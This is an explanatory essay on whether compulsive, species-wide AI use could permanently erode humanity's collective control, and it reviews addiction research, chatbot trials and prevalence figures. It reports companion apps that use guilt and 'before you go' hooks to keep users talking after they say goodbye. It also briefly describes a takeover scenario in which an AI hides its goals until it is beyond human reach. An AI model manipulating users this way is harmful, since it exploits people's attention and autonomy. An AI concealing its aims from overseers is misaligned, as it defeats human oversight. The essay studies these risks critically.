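# Whether a species-wide addiction to AI could reduce humanity's control over its future

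## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Species-wide addiction to AI is a hypothetical existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's long-term future. The worry is that people could come to use AI systems so compulsively, and depend on them for so much, that humanity would lose the ability to choose its own direction. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone dying, and people might still live long, comfortable lives. The idea is speculative and has no standard statement. Parts of it appear in fiction, in an essay on consumer products, in psychiatry and, since 2025, in research on the gradual loss of human influence.

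In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose influence in small steps, without a coordinated grab for power. Addiction would be one way for this to happen. A lonely man talks to a chatbot because he enjoys it, a ministry buys one because it is cheap, and both products work as their makers intended. There is no particular day on which control changes hands. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead concerns a takeover, typically by a capable system that hides its conflict with human interests while people can still switch it off, then puts itself beyond their reach. A laboratory could test every chatbot for hidden hostile goals, find none, and still learn nothing about the risk of gradual loss. People facing a takeover would want to resist but be unable to, whereas they could resist a gradual loss of influence for years but might not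 want to for long enough.

### Addiction, dependence, reliance and control

Addiction here means use that a person cannot reliably limit, that crowds out other things, and that continues despite harm. The argument needs this stricter meaning because in everyday speech almost any heavy use counts as an addiction. The definition is modelled on gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it comes before other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite bad consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's functioning in family life, study, work or another important area, and it would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

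Suppose we apply WHO's definition of gaming disorder to a chatbot instead of a game. A student means to close a companion app at midnight but is still typing at four. She has dropped football and is failing a course, and she goes on like this for a year. She would meet the definition. Another student who spends the same number of hours on the app during a dull summer but stops when term begins would not, because the definition depends on control and harm and sets no limit on hours. WHO adds that, in the available studies, only a small proportion of players have gaming disorder.

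Dependence is broader than addiction. A person depends on something if stopping would cause hardship or distress, whether or not the use is compulsive. For example, a man who has moved abroad depends on an AI translator if he uses it to speak to his landlord, his doctor and his daughter's school. He may use it for only ten minutes a day and feel no craving, but his life would be much harder without it.

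Reliance is ordinary use of a tool for a task. A cook who asks a chatbot to convert cups into grams relies on it, but could use a printed table tomorrow. Reliance can be sensible, and when it goes wrong, the cause is usually misplaced trust. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks that earlier researchers had described, includes an entry on overreliance, in which people trust a system beyond its capabilities and can become emotionally or materially dependent on it. A separate entry covers the loss of agency that may follow when people hand over everyday decisions, from what to eat to which career to pursue.

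These distinctions matter because evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A survey showing that half a population uses AI every day would measure reliance. It might suggest dependence, but it would not show whether the use was compulsive.

The last term, collective control, is the ability of a group of people, acting through their institutions, to notice where society is heading, choose a different direction, and make that choice take effect. A town has collective control when its residents notice that pedestrians are dying on a fast road, vote for a lower speed limit, and get drivers to slow down. Any of these steps can fail on its own. The residents may never learn about the deaths, may be unable to agree on a response, or may pass a rule that nobody enforces.

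### When a loss of control counts as existential

An existential catastrophe, as philosophers use the term, can leave people alive and comfortable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, follow Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which intelligent life from Earth either dies out or survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. On this view, much of the harm of extinction is the loss of everything people could later have done or become. A humanity that survives but can never again decide what happens to its civilization has also lost much of that. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about wealth. They argue that even if living standards never fell below today's, people who could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose would have lost an enormous part of their potential.

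This reasoning depends mostly on permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent human disempowerment from extinction and from irreversible civilizational collapse. They define it as humanity losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining that influence. They write, "Dependence, temporary delegation, or a finite interruption of control is insufficient." The man with the translator falls far short of this threshold. So does a government that lets software decide welfare claims for ten years, dislikes the results, and puts human caseworkers back in charge, because it kept the authority to decide, a workable replacement, and institutions able to make the change.

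Sienicki and Sienicki take meaningful influence to be a practical ability to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions, and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require somebody to watch every machine. People in rich countries already depend on power grids and payment systems that almost none of them understand. That is compatible with control, provided that someone answerable to them can still change how those systems run.

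A little notation helps to keep present weakness apart from permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki write H(t) for the amount of effective influence that people have at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and they stress that nobody has calibrated such a scale. They then take some hazardous process F that AI drives, call the permanent loss of agency E, and define

Q = P(not E | F),

the probability that people avoid the permanent loss, given that the process is under way. H and Q can come apart. A society might have handed over nearly everything, so that H is low, and still be able to take it all back, so that Q is high. It might also look healthy today while its means of reversing course wear away, in which case H is high and Q is low. The argument from addiction is about Q. And a low Q is still only a forecast: it puts the chance of a permanent loss high without showing that the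 loss has occurred.

The same paper shows why a risk estimate could miss this outcome altogether. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe, such as a war or an infrastructure collapse that AI brings about, and let X be any existential outcome. Then

P(X) = P(X and C) + P(X and not C).

The second term covers a slide into permanent dependence without any such disaster. Anyone who adds up only the disasters is in effect assuming that term is zero, and would need to justify that assumption.

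It is hard to prove that a loss of influence is permanent, because people who have not regained it by some date may still do so later. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence of why people would remain unable to regain it, which is much harder to provide than evidence that many people struggle to put down their phones.

### Where the idea came from

An early version of the argument appears in *The Final Circle of Paradise*, a 1965 Soviet novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky in which people discover an electronic drug. According to the summary in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), anyone can build the device from an ordinary radio. It produces hallucinations so pleasant and realistic that users do not want to return to reality, and they die of exhaustion. The device spreads without coercion because it is cheap, easy to copy, and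 very pleasant to use.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that competition pushes companies to make superstimuli, which are artificial stimuli that trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing does. A candy bar, for example, contains more sugar, salt and fat than any food our hunter-gatherer ancestors could have found, and it appeals to tastes that evolved to find nourishing food. Yudkowsky thought video games did something similar to the appetite for challenge and progress. He argued that a studio can take a large share of a rival's customers by making its game slightly harder to put down, so studios are under pressure to do this even after the product starts to hurt people. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He mentioned players who had died after days without rest, and he granted that they were exceptions.

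Turchin and Denkenberger treated mass addiction as a possible global catastrophe and tried to estimate its likelihood. Their central idea is wireheading, which means stimulating the reward system directly instead of through the activities it evolved to encourage. They retell a case that doctors reported in 1986. A woman had electrodes in her brain to relieve chronic pain, and one of them also produced erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. The case also illustrates why researchers distinguish wanting something from liking it. By the end she was using the device compulsively while suffering frequent attacks of anxiety.

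The case of one patient with a wire in her brain is weak evidence about a whole species. Turchin and Denkenberger judged it very unlikely that such technology would directly cause human extinction, and they listed demanding criteria that a catastrophic "super-drug" would have to meet. They argued that societies have coped with dangerous addictions so far because the addictions either spread slowly enough for people to develop countermeasures or affected only a small part of the population. Their main worry was speed. If new ways of stimulating reward arrive faster than customs and laws can adapt, past success may be a poor guide.

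Their version of the harm also differs from the one at issue here. In their account, addiction damages civilization through early deaths, low birth rates and people who stop looking after themselves. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by the same two authors, includes a superaddictive drug created by narrow AI and describes social media addiction as a mild present-day example. But the survey covers only human extinction and the end of civilization. It sets aside wider damage to humanity's potential, so it would leave out a population that was large and healthy but powerless.

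That population became the main concern in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there. They gave superstimuli as one extreme possibility within culture. Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) described a loss of autonomy under AI that acts in humanity's best interests, and named the addict, along with the slave and the prisoner, as the opposite of an autonomous person. Neither paper's argument depends on addiction, but both add to the older stories the idea that losing control over the future could be a catastrophe in itself, even if nobody starves.

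In Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances compared AI companies with drug cartels and thought that the companies had the better business. Cartels sell an illegal product, only a small percentage of people ever become addicted to it, and many of those recover, whereas chatbots are legal, often free, and already used by children for help with homework. Frances accepted that drugs kill many more people each year than chatbots ever will. But he feared that people may become pathologically dependent on chatbots just as chatbots grow more independent of people, and that users may be getting duller while the machines get smarter. He wrote that growing dependence may be "a slippery slope toward species suicide".

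This supports the addiction argument less than it seems to. Frances's explanation of how the species might end is that superintelligent machines decide humans are superfluous and wipe them out. In that scenario a takeover ends the species, and dependence only makes people less able to resist it. He also says, without citing a study, that chatbot dependence is probably lifelong and difficult to cure. Yet he later acknowledges that very few systematic studies of chatbots' psychiatric effects exist, since the products had been widely available for only three years, and he therefore considers it far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals. With so little research, nobody knows yet whether the dependence lasts for life.

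Frances offers a reply from ChatGPT as the clearest possible warning. Asked how it would take over the world, ChatGPT said it would start by making itself too helpful to live without. The question presupposed a takeover and asked for a method. Language models produce text from patterns in what people have written, which includes many stories about machines that win by stealth. The reply isn't evidence that any AI system has such a plan or that any user is dependent on it, because the model could have produced the same sentence if neither were true. Finding out whether people are getting hooked requires studying whether they try to cut down and fail, what they give up, and how they fare when the service disappears.

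### The six conditions

Put together, these strands yield an argument with six parts. All of them have to hold.

1. *Compulsion.* AI use can become compulsive, so that people cannot reliably limit it even when it harms them.
2. *Reach.* The compulsion extends to nearly everyone, or at least to everyone whose refusal would matter.
3. *Loss of ability.* It lowers the abilities that steering a society requires. Part of this would be deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work.
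4. *Loss of institutional influence.* Governments, companies and other institutions stop answering to people.
5. *Persistence.* Nobody corrects the change, and the means of correcting it do not come back.
6. *Real loss.* The result is a loss by standards that people would accept on reflection.

The second clause under reach concerns people whose refusal would matter. A religious community that shuns AI and has no say in national affairs would not preserve collective control, but a few thousand unaffected legislators, judges, engineers and teachers might. The number of users therefore matters less than one might expect, and much depends on who abstains and what they can still do. Turchin and Denkenberger found it difficult to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. This is a fair objection to a literal reading of "species-wide", but a weaker one to the version about people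 whose refusal would matter.

Loss of ability and loss of institutional influence are also easy to confuse. People who reason poorly can still vote a government out of office, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour can stop listening to them even if they are sharp and well informed. A study showing that students write worse essays after a year with a chatbot would be evidence about their abilities, but it would not show how weaker essays lead to an unresponsive state. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every account of AI catastrophe provide separate evidence or argument for each step, since support for one step does not extend to the others.

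Real loss is the only condition that measurement alone could not establish. Krook assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. Many people would disagree, and some might prefer an easy life under good management. Whether this condition is met depends on what they would think after reflection, so neither an addict's contentment nor an outsider's distaste for someone else's way of life is enough to settle it.

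The argument requires all six of its conditions to hold. The probability of that is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is under 2 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they can mislead in the sceptic's favour. Any story will look improbable if it is split into enough steps and each is given a modest probability. The conditions are also not independent. If compulsion had already reached nearly everyone and eroded their judgement, failure to correct course would be much more likely than it seems now, so the later conditions should be given higher probabilities.

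Compulsion separates this argument from related ones. If the first condition is false, and people can always stop using chatbots when they decide to, humanity might still lose its influence by the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition pushes firms and states to replace people whether or not anyone craves AI. Compulsion would add a reason for the failure to turn back, because people could see the problem, still have the power to fix it, resolve to do so, and relapse.

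## How AI use can become compulsive, and whether that is addiction

Enjoyment alone doesn't easily explain why people return to something after deciding to quit. Someone who stops enjoying a restaurant stops going there without needing willpower. The usual explanation for relapse comes from research on drugs and gambling, and it starts with a reward that arrives quickly.

Chatbots provide such rewards on demand. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts by people who said they were hooked. They coined the phrase "AI Genie" for the experience these people described of getting exactly what they wanted with minimal effort. For example, a television viewer who loves a minor character has to wait for the writers to bring him back, but a chatbot user can type one line to start a scene with him, in whatever mood she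 likes, and start again if it disappoints her.

People are more likely to repeat an act when a reward closely follows it. After enough repetitions, a cue such as a dull moment on a bus can trigger the act with little thought. Relief can serve as the reward just as pleasure can. If a lonely man opens a companion app and feels less lonely for an hour, loneliness itself becomes a cue to open the app. He sees nobody during an evening with the app, so he may be lonelier the next day and open it again.

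In the last step, the urge can grow while the enjoyment shrinks. In *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving* (1993), the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system, which produces wanting, overreact to anything associated with the drug. Pleasure need not grow along with wanting, and may fade. Some of the best evidence comes from rats. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it, yet they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar.

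Robinson and Berridge were explaining addiction to drugs, which act on the dopamine system chemically, whereas a chatbot can affect it only through words and sounds. But psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder, which involves no drug, so a chemical does not seem to be necessary. Compulsive chatbot use is therefore possible in principle, but evidence is needed to show whether it occurs.

### Superstimuli and the size of the dose

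Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's bill. Around 1950 the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. He also described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant egg rather than its own. The birds were responding to a few features, such as colour or size. No real bill or egg had ever been so extreme, so having no upper limit on their response had never harmed them.

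People may also recognise good company by a few features, such as prompt replies, interest in what they say, and agreement. A chatbot can supply all of these at any hour, so it could be a superstimulus, which is something that draws a stronger response than the natural thing. But it may only be a convenient substitute. One of the Reddit users had moved away and gone for years without kind human contact, and wrote that a chatbot made them feel loved. For someone that isolated, a chatbot might be better than being alone but still worse than a friend.

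Yudkowsky's point about candy bars and video games was that competing sellers keep raising the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that can help show what the dose is for chatbots and whether more of it works better. The team used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to some trait, in this case relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of being invested in the user. They added a multiple of this vector, λ, to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, while it ran. At λ = +1 the chatbot was at its warmest and most personal, at λ = −1 cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four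 weeks.

Participants found the chatbot most engaging, and grew most attached to it, at about λ = 0.5. They rated the full-strength version lower, perhaps because such warmth from a machine put them off. A seller therefore needs only the amount of warmth that keeps the most customers, so a simple reading of Yudkowsky, in which every seller outdoes the last one forever, fails for this particular trait. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, which is still below the peak. If the result carries over to commercial chatbots, a company could for now gain by making its product warmer.

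This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers commonly train chatbots on users' ratings of single, short conversations, and the warm versions in the trial had their largest advantage in the first conversation.

### Wanting more and liking less

The same trial comes closest so far to testing Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking in chatbot users. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher on engagement, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. To measure wanting, the researchers asked each week how sad participants felt when their conversations ended. Users of the warm versions reported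 about 6 points more sadness, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Yet at the end of the month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of participants with cold chatbots.

This looks like wanting that continues after liking fades, although the trial measured wanting only loosely. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took a little extra time, but they may have been either attached to it or just polite. Because everyone talked on a fixed schedule, we cannot tell from the trial whether anyone would have tried to cut down and failed.

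Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and their liking rose or fell over the month. They report that 23.0 per cent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and they treat this as a sign of dependency forming. If the trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four combinations of rising and falling, so the figure should not be read as a rate of addiction. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed the pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. These are modest effects from short daily conversations over only a month. The team also points out that their findings differ from drug dependence, which a larger dose usually strengthens. They suggest that displacement,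 in which chatting takes time from sleep, exercise or friends, may describe their findings better than addiction does.

Another way to measure how much people want something is to see what they will give up for it. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which AI tools were, under certain conditions, a stronger reward than money for young adults in Bogotá. This shows that people value the tools, but it does not by itself show addiction, since people would also pay a lot to keep their electricity.

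### Staying after saying goodbye

A better place to look for impaired control is the moment someone tries to stop. The Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o, playing the user, held 200 conversations with each of six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the farewell were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going, and some hinted at a secret to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so the behaviour is not an inevitable result of the technology.

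To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell. In a further experiment, the "before you go" message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a bond built up over time.

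Curiosity explained the extra time people spent after the unfinished sentence, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Three quarters of the people who kept typing repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Staying in a chat without enjoying it needn't involve craving, even though it sounds like wanting without liking. If a chatbot mentioned "one more thing" as they were leaving, most people would ask what it was. The paper's headline finding, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, is also less alarming given that the largest effect was about 80 seconds and a few messages. The experiment does show that a line of text can delay people who have already decided to leave, and an app could use such a line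 every night.

In the paper's last study, which bears on Yudkowsky's argument, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of these farewells from an imaginary app and asked about their reactions. People were much more inclined to give up the app when the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm. Their inclination to quit was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. The curiosity hook scored 43, no worse than the neutral farewell. If real customers react the same way, competition would eliminate the clumsy tactics and leave the one that held people longest.

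### A simple model of habit

None of this requires an unusual brain. Economists describe habits with a stock that use builds up and time wears down. Let S(t) be the stock on day t, meaning the extent to which past use raises today's desire, and let x(t) be the hours of use that day. Then

S(t+1) = r × (S(t) + x(t)),

where r is the share that carries over to the next day. Suppose that r is 0.9 and that someone who has never used a chatbot starts using one for an hour a day. Her stock is 0.9 after the first day and 1.71 after the second, and it eventually settles at 9, because 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9. If she then stops for a week, the stock falls to 9 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.3. Nearly half the pull is still there, which may be why a week off can feel like a failure even when it is working. After a month it would be below 0.4. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements of chatbot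 users.

Now suppose the stock also affects her use, so that each day she spends one hour plus b hours for each unit of stock. If b is 0.05, her use settles at about 1.8 hours a day. If b is 0.1, it settles at ten hours. Above roughly 0.11, it keeps growing until it fills the day. So a small difference in how strongly habit increases use could lead two people with the same app to spend very different amounts of time on it.

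The equation would describe flossing just as well, since it contains neither harm nor regret. Economists disagree about what to add. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed that people foresee the whole process. A smoker knows that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving, counts that as part of the price, and smokes only if it is still worth it. On this view heavy use is no evidence of a mistake, and a device that stopped people from exceeding a limit would be worthless to them. (Whether a dependence that someone has chosen can still be a loss of control is a separate question.)

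The alternative is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose an hour of late-night chatting gives a student 10 units of pleasure and 12 units of tiredness the next day. On Monday, when he thinks about Wednesday night, both are in the future and the tiredness is greater, so he resolves to go to bed instead. On Wednesday night, the pleasure is immediate and he discounts the tiredness by 30 per cent, to 8.4. He chats, regrets it, and makes the same resolution for Friday. Unlike Becker and Murphy's smoker, he would welcome a limit he could set in advance.

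In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for habit and self-control problems in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down on social media for a few weeks, and these people still used it less after the payments ended, as one would expect of a habit. They gave others a way to limit their own future screen time. People who fully controlled their use would have no reason to set limits, but the limits reduced use substantially. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use. People would presumably have chosen the rest anyway. A similar experiment with chatbots would provide better evidence about compulsion than any questionnaire.

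### Heavy users and people who say they are addicted

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use.

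The study does not establish that heavy use causes dependence, because the team did not randomise the amount of use. People who were already becoming lonelier or more attached may have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could account for the slight average fall in loneliness over the month. Few participants were heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

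The randomised comparisons do not show that a more human-like chatbot is more habit-forming. At equal daily use, people with either voice were less dependent than people who typed, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the voices also led people to talk for longer. Conversations on personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence than conversations on topics of the user's choice. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, emotional conversations increased reliance compared with conversations about politics. The two trials used different chatbots, questions and comparison groups, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they also do not establish which designs are habit-forming.

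The people whom the addiction argument has in mind are easier to find on Reddit. Shen and colleagues searched 14 forums for posts and comments from the release of ChatGPT to April 2025, and analysed 334 entries in which people reported addictive use of their own. They found three types:

- *Escapist Roleplay* (125 entries): people immersed in fictional worlds that they built with chatbots, sometimes with a large cast of characters.
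- *Pseudosocial Companion* (86 entries): people attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist.
- *Epistemic Rabbit Hole* (13 entries): people who could not stop asking questions.

The other 110 entries had no identifiable type. Few entries involved question-askers, whose use is closest to ordinary work with a chatbot. If the pattern holds elsewhere, compulsive use occurs mainly in fiction and companionship, and a civil servant who drafts memos with an AI model is less likely to become addicted than a teenager who talks with AI characters.

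Symptoms came up in 197 of the entries. In 109 of these the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts, in 63 it interfered with the rest of life, in 45 the person had tried to cut down and relapsed, and in 38 stopping caused distress. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and had lost interest in everything else. This fits the definition of addiction. Some people did recover. Simply trying to break the habit was rated helpful in 13 of the 28 entries that assessed it. Roleplayers rated finding a hobby or another outlet helpful more often, in 18 of 19 entries, and lonely people with a chatbot companion reported success when they made real friends. People who had recovered may have been more willing to post, so these are not cure rates.

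### The dispute over the diagnosis

No official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. ICD-11 includes gaming disorder, and the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, describes internet gaming disorder, which requires meeting at least five of nine criteria within a year, but neither has an entry for chatbots. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) think this is right. They see the worry about "ChatGPT addiction" as one of many moral panics about new technology. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that research on chatbots does not provide it. They fear that the label will lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

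One objection to the idea of ChatGPT addiction concerns how it is measured. Researchers have developed at least four scales for it, all modelled on criteria for substance use. On such a scale, a programmer who gives a chatbot more work every month and would be upset to lose it might seem to show tolerance and withdrawal, when he only finds it useful.

A broader review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), gives the critics some support. It covered 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, most of them collected data at only one point in time, and more than half studied students. Researchers used "dependence" to mean compulsive use, emotional attachment, or letting a machine do one's thinking, and they often measured something other than what they had defined. Data from a single point in time can show that lonely people use chatbots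 more, but not whether the loneliness or the heavier use came first.

Shen and colleagues reply that the Reddit users they studied provide concrete cases of the harm that the critics say is missing. They agree that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as a disease, but add that people also suffer when real problems go undiagnosed. They note that experts still disagree about the formal status of gaming disorder but agree that some gamers suffer serious harm.

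The reply refutes the claim that nobody has such a problem, but it doesn't provide the evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues ask for. Shen and colleagues sought out people who described themselves as addicted, and no clinician examined them. People also readily call themselves addicted. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported on a study in which 824 adults rated their own Instagram use. Once the researchers hinted that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants adopted that view, many of them without real symptoms.

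For some users, the problem may not be new. Twenty-two of the roleplay entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, and some of these people had struggled with it before they used a chatbot. The chatbot may have made their existing problem worse, which would still be harmful but would not be the "distinct behavioral phenomenon" that Shen and colleagues believe they have found.

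Reports of withdrawal are equally ambiguous. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, describes these reactions as similar to withdrawal, though no clinician could diagnose an addiction from them. In Psychiatric Times, Frances interpreted users' fury at a less engaging version of ChatGPT the same way, saying they needed their fix. But people also grieve when a friend moves away and complain when a company spoils a product. Such distress shows dependence, but it doesn't show whether these users had been trying to stop.

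We can infer little about the danger from the lack of a diagnosis for AI addiction. A problem can exist before anyone has defined it well enough to diagnose, and a technology could seriously harm a society without making anyone clinically ill.

### If the word is "habit"

Even if the critics are right that "habit" is the better word for nearly everyone, much of the argument still holds. Past use would still increase later desire, and companies would still earn more by strengthening that desire. People could still lose skills, since someone who lets a chatbot write all her letters gets no practice, whether or not she feels any craving. Institutions could also stop answering to people even if those people had never been addicted to anything.

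If AI use were only a habit, relapse would no longer explain why people fail to turn back. Habits fade when circumstances change, as the stock does in the model, and someone with a habit can set a limit and keep to it. A society of habitual users who saw that they were losing control could restrict the technology and, after a short period of complaint, get used to the restrictions.

Present bias falls somewhere between the two. The student who keeps meaning to go to bed cannot reliably limit his use, but an automatic cut-off at midnight would solve his problem, and he would welcome it. The Reddit user who deletes the app and downloads it again has a worse problem, because she undoes her own limits. The strong form of the compulsion condition requires a great many people like her, but experiments so far have mostly found that people stay for another minute or feel a little sadder when the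 conversation ends.

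## How common compulsive use is, and whether it could reach nearly everyone

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini and Meta AI have about a billion each. These totals can't be added together, because Google and Meta count monthly rather than weekly users and many people use more than one product.

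All of these figures count anyone who used the product even once in the period, whether for one soup recipe or all night.

The broadest estimate of how many users may be too attached to ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI was looking for people who might be so attached to the model that their relationships, well-being or obligations suffered. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the list of past announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people. The same report puts weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, which would mean about 1.8 million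 people at the same rate, but OpenAI has changed its models since the estimate, and the rate may have changed too.

The 0.15 per cent figure could be too high. OpenAI explains that a system for detecting something rare has to tolerate false alarms to catch many of the real cases. Suppose one user in 1,000 really is attached in this way, and the system catches eight in ten of them but also wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15 per cent of all users, and nearly half of those flagged would not be attached in this way.

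The figure could, however, greatly underestimate compulsive use. Someone who cannot stop asking ChatGPT about naval history may never express affection for it, and someone who has failed to quit five times may not tell the chatbot. The estimate also covers a single week, so it misses people whose compulsive use occurred a month earlier, and it excludes companion apps such as Replika, where attachment is probably more common.

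OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, when it started working with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The two teams ran Fang and colleagues' month-long trial and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but this doesn't show how common compulsive use is.

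### Why reported cases cannot give a rate

Much higher percentages are also cited. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm and found compulsive use in 13.0 per cent of them and lost sleep in 15.7 per cent. The 13 per cent covers only people who reported harm, so it doesn't show how common compulsive use is among all chatbot users, millions of whom had no harm to report.

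A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. If 1 per cent of a million users were compulsive, and each was 50 times as likely as anyone else to answer a call for stories about chatbot harm, about a third of the stories would come from compulsive users. If only 0.1 per cent were compulsive, about one story in 20 would. Researchers can't work out the true rate from the stories unless they know how much more likely compulsive users are to respond. The Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues collected are a more extreme case. The researchers kept only posts by people who described addictive use, so the posts can show what the problem is like but not how common it is.

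Surveys that recruit volunteers have a milder version of the same problem. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who all used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. The team recruited them through a company newsletter for interns and Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Interns and paid survey-takers probably spend more time at a computer than most people their age.

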